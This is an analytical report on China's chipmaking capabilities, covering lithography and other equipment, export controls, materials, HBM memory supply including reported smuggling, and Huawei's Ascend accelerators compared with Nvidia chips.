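Etching and deposition are China's strongest areas. NAURA, based in Beijing, makes both kinds of machine, while AMEC of Shanghai is best known for etchers. AMEC's revenue and profit each grew by more than 30% in 2025. US controls have probably helped these companies by making foreign machines harder to get and by leaving SMIC dependent on multiple patterning, which requires more etching and deposition machines.

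Some accounts exaggerate how far these companies have come. Tom's Hardware ranks NAURA fifth in the world by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA, but its own figures make that hard to believe. NAURA's revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 was 27.1 billion yuan, or about $4 billion, while KLA sells roughly $12 billion of equipment and services a year. NAURA has still grown quickly from its 2020 revenue of 6 billion yuan.

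Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Axcelis, lead this market. Kingstone of Shanghai is the main Chinese specialist, and NAURA entered the business in 2025.

Inspection machines detect defects, and related tools measure line widths, film thickness and the alignment between layers. China's weakness in this equipment matters more than the machines' modest cost suggests, because engineers have to find defects before they can fix them. Poor inspection therefore makes it slower to improve yields, which are already a problem for SMIC.

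SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company widely linked to Huawei, is trying to make almost every type of chipmaking tool. It showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, three months after BIS put it on the Entity List, and reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan of orders by September. But in March 2026, one of SMIC's founders and the heads of NAURA, YMTC (a memory maker) and Empyrean (a design software company) jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation.

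Since the end of 2025, China has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half the equipment from domestic makers. The rule hasn't been published, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials apply it when companies seek approval to build or expand factories, and relax it for advanced production lines where Chinese tools aren't available. A factory can comply without buying any Chinese lithography machines, though Tom's Hardware argues that the rule guarantees customers for them. If lithography takes a quarter of the equipment budget, the factory can buy all its lithography machines from ASML and still reach 50% by spending two-thirds of the remaining budget on Chinese equipment. The rule mainly favours companies like NAURA and AMEC.

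### China's own DUV machines

Even the 18% share for lithography probably overstates Chinese makers' progress. Most of it consists of machines for older chips and for packaging, and it is unlikely to be a share of spending. Chinese factories bought roughly €8 billion of machines from ASML in 2025. If that was the other 82% of their lithography spending, Chinese makers would have sold them about €1.8 billion of machines. In December 2025 SMEE, the state-backed company that has long led China's lithography effort, won a contract to supply a scanner for about 110 million yuan. Chinese makers would have had to sell well over a hundred scanners at that price to reach €1.8 billion.

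The most advanced lithography machine SMEE sells is a 90 nm model. It announced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023, but no factory has used it. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) reports that SMEE's staff said at the trade show in March 2026 that its fully in-house lithography systems had entered mass production. That may well be true of its older types of machine, but those can't make AI accelerators.

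A newer project is closer to what SMIC needs. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a Reuters report by Potkin, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of capital. Potkin's source said it had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with SiCarrier.

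Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML (2026) says it has capacity for around 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to add 30% in 2027. If both companies keep to their plans, Aishengna will make about one machine for every eight or nine of ASML's in 2027.

The term "mass production" overstates the progress, since there are only five machines and they still need testing. The first ones are meant for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, which will test them on production lines. The machine can reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. Its speed is unknown, as is its overlay, which is how accurately it lines up one pattern with the one below. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that high-volume production needs speed,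 accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers, which a handful of new machines can't demonstrate.

The machines also contain foreign parts. Tom's Hardware says that many critical components come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers have limited output. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the advanced DUV machine that Yuliangsheng co-developed uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both are right, the lenses probably reached China indirectly, for example from older ASML machines. Indirect supply might provide enough lenses for a few prototypes, but it is a poor basis for making 20 machines a year.

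The same report says that Huawei is paying for much of this work and persuading factories to test the results. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, described Huawei's role as project management. A lithography machine needs thousands of suppliers, and a factory has to give up production time to debug it. Huawei can help with both because it has money and is one of SMIC's most important customers.

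### What an EUV machine has to do

DUV machines made in China would at best replace ones the country already owns. An EUV machine would let Chinese factories print the finest layers in far fewer passes, but it is much harder to build.

ASML's light source drops about 50,000 beads of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each bead, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the whole optical path has to be in a vacuum, and mirrors have to do the work of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, on a surface polished almost to the level of atoms. Even then it reflects only about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, including one from the patterned mask, the share that remains is

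$$0.7^{11} \approx 0.02$$

Only about 12 watts from a 600-watt source reach the wafer, so the source has to be very powerful. The machine also has to keep the mask and the wafer aligned to about a nanometre while moving them at high speed in opposite directions.

Reuters first reported a Chinese EUV prototype in December 2025. According to *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, StratNews Global's shortened version of the report, former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse engineering in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen and finished it in early 2025. It filled a factory-sized space and generated EUV light, but it had produced no working chips. Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. Everything public about the machine comes from unnamed sources, and neither the government nor Huawei has confirmed it.

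The prototype produces EUV light, but the optics were the main obstacle because only Zeiss makes mirrors good enough for EUV. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* says the project was salvaging parts from older machines and buying others through middlemen who made the purchases hard to trace. The prototype is therefore evidence that Chinese engineers can assemble and run a light source, but not that Chinese suppliers can make the parts.

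The government wants working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are for working chips, not for a factory that can make them economically. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first demonstration in 2001 to commercial production in 2019, according to IO+'s *China's all or nothing race for chip independence*. China could be faster, because it knows that the method works and has hired people who built the original. In March 2025, Chinese media reported that Huawei would start trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed the reports.

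Published results suggest that Chinese EUV light sources still fall short of commercial performance. A team under Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, has converted 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, and Tom's Hardware puts the commercial requirement at about 5.5%. At the Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhao Yongpeng's group, which makes plasma with an electric discharge as well as a laser, has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts for ASML's production sources.

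In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production and says the main problems are power and long-term stability. Exposing a wafer at 15 watts would take about 40 times as long as at 600 watts. A few days later, Jo (2026) was similarly sceptical in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. There is still no report of a Chinese EUV machine printing a usable wafer.

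### Buying and maintaining foreign machines

For now, China's advanced chips depend on the ASML machines it already has, though it is still buying older models. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. ASML expects China to make up about 20% of its total sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

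Chinese purchases have held up well in euros, although these percentages suggest the collapse that the headline of heise online's *Lithography systems* predicted in October 2025. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion this year, so China's fifth would be about €9 billion including servicing, compared with roughly €8 billion for machines alone in 2025. China's share fell mostly because the AI boom increased orders from everyone else. Chinese purchases also picked up during the year. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) puts them at about €2.7 billion in the third quarter, which was 23% of ASML's sales and nearly as much as in the previous two quarters combined.

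American and Japanese toolmakers also rely heavily on China. The country accounted for 43% of Lam Research's revenue in the quarter to September 2025, about 30% of Applied Materials' in the fiscal year to October 2025, and around 40% of Tokyo Electron's in the year to March 2025. Chinese spending on equipment reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024 and fell in 2025, but the industry association SEMI expects China to remain the largest buyer through 2027.

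These sales are legal because the controls depend on the machine and on the factory that will use it:

- **United States:** Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to supply American tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Americans also need one to service equipment there. Factories making older chips can still buy most tools.
- **Netherlands:** ASML has never been allowed to ship an EUV machine to China. Since 2023 the Dutch government has also required licences for newer immersion DUV models, and it extended the requirement to some older ones in 2024. In October 2025 heise online still listed the Twinscan NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine, among the models that ASML could sell to China.
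- **Japan:** Since July 2023 exporters have needed licences to send China 23 types of equipment, including some for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning.

A factory can use the same immersion machine to make 28 nm chips or, with multiple patterning, 7 nm chips. This leaves a gap in the licensing system, because a government can license a sale for the older process but can't easily check what the factory prints afterwards.

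Maintenance gives foreign governments influence even over machines China already owns. Lasers and optical parts wear out, and engineers must regularly realign the machines. Chinese factories have prepared for a cut-off by hiring independent engineers and buying grey-market parts for older ASML machines. These measures may keep a machine running, but small losses of accuracy and running time matter a lot when each chip layer takes several passes.

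The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, was aimed at this weakness. The original text would have banned sales of immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC and the servicing of machines already installed there. It gave the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. A version of the bill is now part of the annual defence bill, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, quote Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that negotiators had softened it but that it would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies can currently export to China. Shepardson and Freifeld don't say whether the servicing ban survived. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

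ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the act would speed up China's development of competing machines. According to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the same week that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation. The two statements are consistent, since Chinese factories have little reason to risk production on an untested machine while they can still buy from ASML. But ASML has billions of euros in Chinese sales to protect. Even if Dassen is right about the long run, the act could reduce China's chip output for years, because a servicing ban would hurt SMIC long before Aishengna could supply enough replacements.

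### Photoresist and other materials

Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, needs a different formula for each wavelength, and traces of metal can ruin a batch. Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, make most of the advanced kinds.

Chinese suppliers are well established in resists for older chips, and Red Avenue sells resist for 248 nm light. Nata Opto-electronic makes some for the 193 nm light that SMIC uses for its advanced chips, but Japanese products still dominate there. A factory that switches to a Chinese resist, even a good one, has to retest every layer that uses it, which can take a year or more and risks reducing the number of working dies.

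Japan's 2023 export controls covered equipment but not ordinary DUV photoresist. If Japan did cut off photoresist supplies, Chinese factories would be affected quickly, because photoresist typically keeps for months rather than years. A factory can run a stockpiled scanner for a decade, but it can't stockpile enough usable resist to last that long.

Silicon wafers are less of a weakness. Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO lead the market, but China's National Silicon Industry Group and Eswin make the 300 mm wafers that advanced factories use. Mask blanks, the very flat plates onto which circuit patterns are written, are harder to replace, and Japan's Hoya is a leading supplier.

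### Chip design software

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together held roughly four-fifths of the Chinese market for chip design software in 2025. Empyrean, the largest Chinese supplier, has a full set of tools for analogue circuits and display panels, but it covers only part of the design process for digital circuits, which make up most of an accelerator. A designer can't easily fill the gaps with other suppliers' tools, because the tools have to share data and match the factory's models of its transistors.

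The licence requirement that BIS imposed from late May to 2 July 2025 tested this dependence. Synopsys stopped taking new orders in China. The requirement was too brief to stop much design work, because customers could keep using software they had already installed. A longer ban would have cut them off from updates and support, and eventually from the tools themselves as their licences expired. It would also have been expensive for the sellers, since China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue in 2024 and 12% of Cadence's.

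Since August 2022, a narrower control has covered software for designing gate-all-around transistors, which leading factories use at about 3 nm and below. It has little effect on Chinese accelerators today because SMIC still makes an older type of transistor, but it would matter if SMIC caught up.

US restrictions have cut Huawei off from normal access to American chip-design software since 2019, but it has still designed several generations of Kirin and Ascend chips. In 2023 it said that it and its partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nm and above. That doesn't explain how it designed its 7 nm chips, and it hasn't said publicly whether it used newer in-house tools, old copies of American ones or both. A smaller company without thousands of engineers would find this much harder.

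### China's control of minerals

China could trade rare-earth magnets for an end to the software ban because the United States also depends on China for materials. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and polishing compounds. It also produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium, which goes into radio chips, power electronics and LEDs.

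China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The resulting shortages affected carmakers first and helped persuade Washington to negotiate.

China went much further that October, with rules that would have required a licence for some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It would have reviewed applications case by case for uses in chips at 14 nm and below. The rules could have affected the supply chains of ASML and TSMC. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the gallium and germanium ban until 27 November 2026. The licence requirements it had introduced in April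 2025 stayed in force.

ASML uses rare earths in its machines, but Dassen said at the time that the company had enough for "the next couple of months", according to The Edge Singapore. He said the effect on the wider industry was very hard to predict. Stocks like these limit what China can achieve with a short embargo. A longer one would do more damage, but it would also give other countries a reason to build refineries. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of processing aluminium ore, so companies elsewhere could produce more of it if they expected prices to stay high. Such plants would take years to build, and China could make them unprofitable by resuming cheap exports.

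## High-bandwidth memory as a limit on output

An accelerator needs memory as well as processor dies, and in 2026 memory is probably the scarcer part in China. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and since the end of 2024 US rules have stopped them from selling the advanced kinds to Chinese customers. Chinese companies stocked up before the rules took effect and have been using up that stock since. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce a replacement.

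### How HBM is built

Most computer memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. An ordinary DRAM module plugs into a circuit board and sends data over 64 wires. If each wire carries 6.4 billion bits a second, the module delivers about 51 gigabytes a second. HBM uses the same kind of memory cell with far more wires. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that currently earns most of the industry's HBM revenue, has 1,024 data connections. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives a speed of at least 9.2 billion bits a second for each of them:

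$$\frac{1{,}024 \times 9.2}{8} \approx 1{,}180 \text{ gigabytes a second}$$

One stack is therefore about 23 times as fast as the module.

A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the memory has to sit beside the processor. The memory maker etches holes through each DRAM die, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than a sheet of paper. It then stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die and joins them with bumps of solder. CXMT's design has about 3,000 vertical connections per layer. Finally, a packaging company mounts the stacks and the processor on a shared base called an interposer.

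HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to meet stricter requirements, so fewer pass testing. Stacking causes further losses, because heat and pressure can crack or warp the thin silicon and one bad layer can ruin the stack. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 (the generation before HBM3E) are good and that 70% of its stacks survive assembly. On those assumptions, only about 25% of the dies end up in a working stack.

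Taller stacks are even harder to make. If every layer has the same chance of surviving, a 70% survival rate for eight-layer stacks implies about 95.6% per layer. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

### Memory speed and tokens per second

Memory speed sets a ceiling on how fast a chip can serve a single user:

$$\text{tokens per second} \leq \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

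Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which take up 37 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Huawei's Ascend 910C reads 3.2 terabytes a second from memory, so it can generate at most 3,200 ÷ 37, or about 86, tokens a second for one user. Faster arithmetic wouldn't raise that limit, because generating 86 tokens a second takes only about 6 trillion operations a second, and an H100 can perform nearly a thousand trillion.

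The calculation doesn't account for the whole model being too big for one chip. Operators split it across many chips, which also combines their bandwidth. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use one read of the parameters for several of them, but it also keeps working data for every conversation and has to reread that data for each token. With long conversations or many users, this data can take up more memory than the parameters in use, so operators need memory that is large as well as fast.

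### The smaller of two supplies

Leaving aside packaging losses, the number of accelerators a company can finish is

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{working processor dies}}{\text{dies per package}},\ \frac{\text{working memory stacks}}{\text{stacks per package}}\right)$$

Extra dies are useless without memory to go with them, and the reverse is also true. To find out which is scarcer, one has to count both. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, and its breakdown follows the memory:

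| Accelerator | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 950DT, the faster version of the Ascend 950, has two processor dies and four HBM stacks. The 320,000 units in the table therefore need about 1.3 million stacks and 640,000 dies.

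SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that, with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which would take over 10 million processor dies. The 950PRs and 910Cs in the table need about 2.4 million. The other 7.6 million would be enough for 3.8 million 950DTs, about twelve times as many as the memory allows, so on these figures memory is clearly the limit.

On a lower estimate of SMIC's output, Huawei would run out of dies before memory. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned on at most 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line in 2026, enough for only 800,000 accelerators. But the plan dates from 2025, and the Wall Street Journal has since reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units, which would take 3 million dies. If shipments come close to 1.5 million, memory is the tighter limit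 on Huawei's best chips.

The table also shows how much Huawei still depends on foreign memory. Of the 750,000 accelerators with HBM, 510,000 (68%) would use stacks made abroad.

### The foreign stock

BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Buyers had months of warning from reports of the coming rules. SemiAnalysis estimates that China acquired 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which shipped 7 million of those in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers and had spare stock. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

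In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out by the end of that year. Epoch AI thinks it will last into 2026, assuming that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei had built about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them if a fifth of the packages failed. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs after similar losses. Memory smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000 in the table.

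Both estimates start from 13 million stacks, so they don't confirm each other, and the 80% share is an assumption. The evidence that Huawei used foreign memory at all is stronger, because a teardown of the 910C found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The remaining stock is mostly HBM2E, which is a generation older than HBM3 and too slow for the 950DT, so even a larger stock than Epoch AI estimates would mainly let Huawei keep making its previous accelerator for longer.

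### Memory salvaged from other packages

The US rules restrict HBM sold on its own, but whether they restrict a package containing both a processor and HBM depends on the processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information into how dealers use this gap. One smuggler runs a company that designs processors too weak for data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers take them into mainland China, where workshops heat them until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

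A broker in Shenzhen said that an HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that the whole accelerator sells for about $20,000. Salvaged memory might make sense for a customer desperate for computing power, but it would be very expensive for mass production.

The method is plausible, and Wang and colleagues heard similar accounts from people in the industry, but its scale is unknown. Stan quotes TechRadar's complaint that the report relies on anonymous dealers and cites no volumes, seizures or failure rates. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020.

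Epoch AI admits that its figure of 80,000 accelerators with smuggled memory is also speculative. It estimated the amount of memory by dividing unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies accused of involvement by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. The Shenzhen price works out at more than $100 a gigabyte. Distributors presumably charge much less than street brokers, but if their prices have risen too, the same revenue represents far less memory.

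### CXMT and its partners

CXMT's founder and the city government of Hefei started the company in 2016, when three companies already dominated the DRAM industry. It built its first products on patents and documents from Qimonda, a German manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2009. It hired Qimonda engineers and recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. The company is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10% of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

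HBM has been much harder. CXMT sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, according to Zuhair's *China’s CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei*, but Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that the project slipped to the second half of 2026. By June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 for HBM3E, because customers would want something more competitive in 2027. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* then reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities.

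Two people familiar with the matter put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, as recipients, and says that limited production is now under way. Samsung is already selling HBM4 and sending customers samples of its successor.

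The reported yield is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues modelled four months earlier for the simpler HBM3. If both figures are about right, CXMT has moved up a generation at about the same yield. It would still need nearly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same output, assuming similar dies.

CXMT has plenty of wafers but uses few for HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM took about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expect it to take 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. *CXMT to Dedicate 20% of Production to HBM3 in 2026* (2026), an AI-written news summary, gives a much higher figure of 60,000 for 2026. CXMT's filings make that figure hard to believe. Ordinary DRAM brought in about 99% of its 2025 revenue, and the prospectus for its share sale doesn't mention HBM, although a company worried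 about US sanctions might have reason to leave it out.

Making the DRAM dies seems to be the main difficulty. CXMT has to improve them without EUV, so it faces the same extra patterning steps as SMIC. US rules also restrict some of the tools that etch and fill the vertical holes, but Epoch AI lists most of the equipment for bonding and cutting as uncontrolled, and CXMT works with experienced Chinese packaging companies such as Tongfu.

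Other Chinese companies are further behind:

- **XMC** is a Wuhan chipmaker affiliated with YMTC. Epoch AI assumes that it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.
- **YMTC** mainly makes flash storage and already bonds wafers together for those products, which is useful experience for HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* suggests that YMTC and XMC could assemble stacks from CXMT's dies. There is little public evidence of how much HBM YMTC makes, if any.
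- **JHICC** is developing an older generation, HBM2, on mature equipment. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) said in January that its HBM was still in early testing.
- **SwaySure** is reportedly building a DRAM factory in Shenzhen with backing from Huawei and the state, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) notes that Huawei denies claims that it operates such factories.

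### Huawei's own memory

The Ascend 950 series is Huawei's first with memory it designed itself, though the company has given few details of production, according to The Straits Times. Huawei seems to have designed the series' two versions around the memory shortage.

The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory that can be read at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the older 910C. Epoch AI thinks this memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor to be HBM. In the single-user example above, the chip could generate at most 43 tokens a second. But Huawei sells it mainly for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. The chip can process thousands of prompt tokens together after reading the parameters once, so slow memory matters much less. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for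 the 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second and is better at generating the answer.

It isn't clear who makes the 950DT's memory. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, says that Huawei hasn't named the source and that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. Designing memory doesn't guarantee a supply of it. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. If so, Huawei doesn't expect Chinese suppliers to meet its needs in 2027.

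Huawei is also working on a more ambitious design, which its researchers will present at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) describes a stack with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. The extra connections would let Huawei use slower DRAM, because 4,096 connections at 4 billion bits a second each carry as much data as 2,048 at 8 billion. Wang and colleagues think custom memory of this kind could remove China's disadvantage in bandwidth.

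The design may be hard to manufacture because it bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them, so the manufacturer can't pick out the working dies first. If 80% of the dies on each wafer worked and the faults fell at random, only 33% of the stacks would have five working layers. Spare circuits could rescue some of the others. A conference paper can show that the design works, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone can produce it by the million.

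### Forecasts and the worldwide shortage

Investors are more hopeful than most analysts. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026), a fund manager cites market expectations that Huawei's capacity for the Ascend 950 and 960 will rise to more than 100,000 a month, or even several hundred thousand. The lower figure, 1.2 million a year, is close to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which includes almost 1.1 million 950s. Fitting them all with HBM would be the hard part. If all 1.2 million were 950DTs, Huawei would need 4.8 million stacks, about five times what Epoch AI expects it to get from Chinese suppliers in 2026.

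Demand for the 950DT is already high. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in one data centre, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

The low estimates for 2026 depend heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in December, and that turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes five months. Those two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Much of the memory from this year's expansion should therefore reach finished accelerators in 2027. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese suppliers provide in 2026, falling to 11 times as much in 2028. That forecast assumes that CXMT improves its yields and devotes a fifth of its wafers to HBM.

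The worldwide memory shortage makes that choice expensive. CXMT's average DRAM price more than quadrupled over the three quarters to March 2026, with successive rises of 63%, 68% and 57%. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds over three times as much sellable memory as a wafer of HBM, and currently earns CXMT a much better margin. A company interested only in profit would make as little HBM as it could, but Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM. The high profits on ordinary DRAM will help to pay for it.

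The memory shortage is already hurting Chinese accelerator makers. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs rose, and *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) adds that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened. Switching to LPDDR, as Huawei probably did for the 950PR, helps only partly because phone and computer makers are competing for the same memory. The shortage also gives foreign HBM makers less reason to risk breaking US rules, since they can sell everything they produce to lawful customers. Nvidia is affected too and is considering less memory for its next flagship, but it can still buy from all three leading suppliers.

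## Chinese accelerators and the clusters built from them

Huawei makes about half of China's accelerators, so its Ascend chips are the best guide to what the country can build with the dies and memory it has. A single Ascend is far behind Nvidia's current products. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds or thousands of them into one machine, which uses more electricity and more of the parts China is short of.

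### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

Most of the Huawei figures below come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech in which Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, set out the company's plans up to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* adds memory figures for the 910C and the 960. The Nvidia figures come from Nvidia and exclude the speedup its chips get on matrices in which half the values are zero. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. A dash means that the chip lacks that number format or that the specifications omit the power figure.

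| Chip | 8-bit PFLOPS | 4-bit PFLOPS | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 (at 16 bits) | – | 128 | 3.2 | – | Shipping since 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | – | Shipping since early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 | – | Volume supply due around the end of 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | – | Announced for early 2027 |
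| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | – | 96 | 4.0 | 400 | Shipping since 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 700 | Shipping since 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 1,100–1,400 | Shipping since 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 | – | Due in the second half of 2026 |

The 950DT's nearest Nvidia equivalent is the H200. The 950DT has about the same amount of memory and 83% of the bandwidth, but it does only half as much 8-bit arithmetic. It clearly beats the H20, with the same bandwidth and more than three times the arithmetic.

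The 950 scores about 8,000 on total processing performance, the measure in the US export rules, against 12,500 for the 910C it replaces, because Huawei gave it much smaller dies. But the 950 can use shorter numbers. Epoch AI notes that it handles 8-bit floating-point numbers natively, which the 910C doesn't, and runs twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. It also exchanges data with other chips 2.5 times as fast as the 910C.

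Nvidia's lead is largest at 4 bits, where a B300 is nearly seven times as fast as a 950 and a Rubin 17.5 times. The lead is smaller per dollar. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The 950DT could therefore be decent value for generating long answers, although Huawei's recent price rises may mean that it costs more than $20,000.

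### What Huawei promised and what it has delivered

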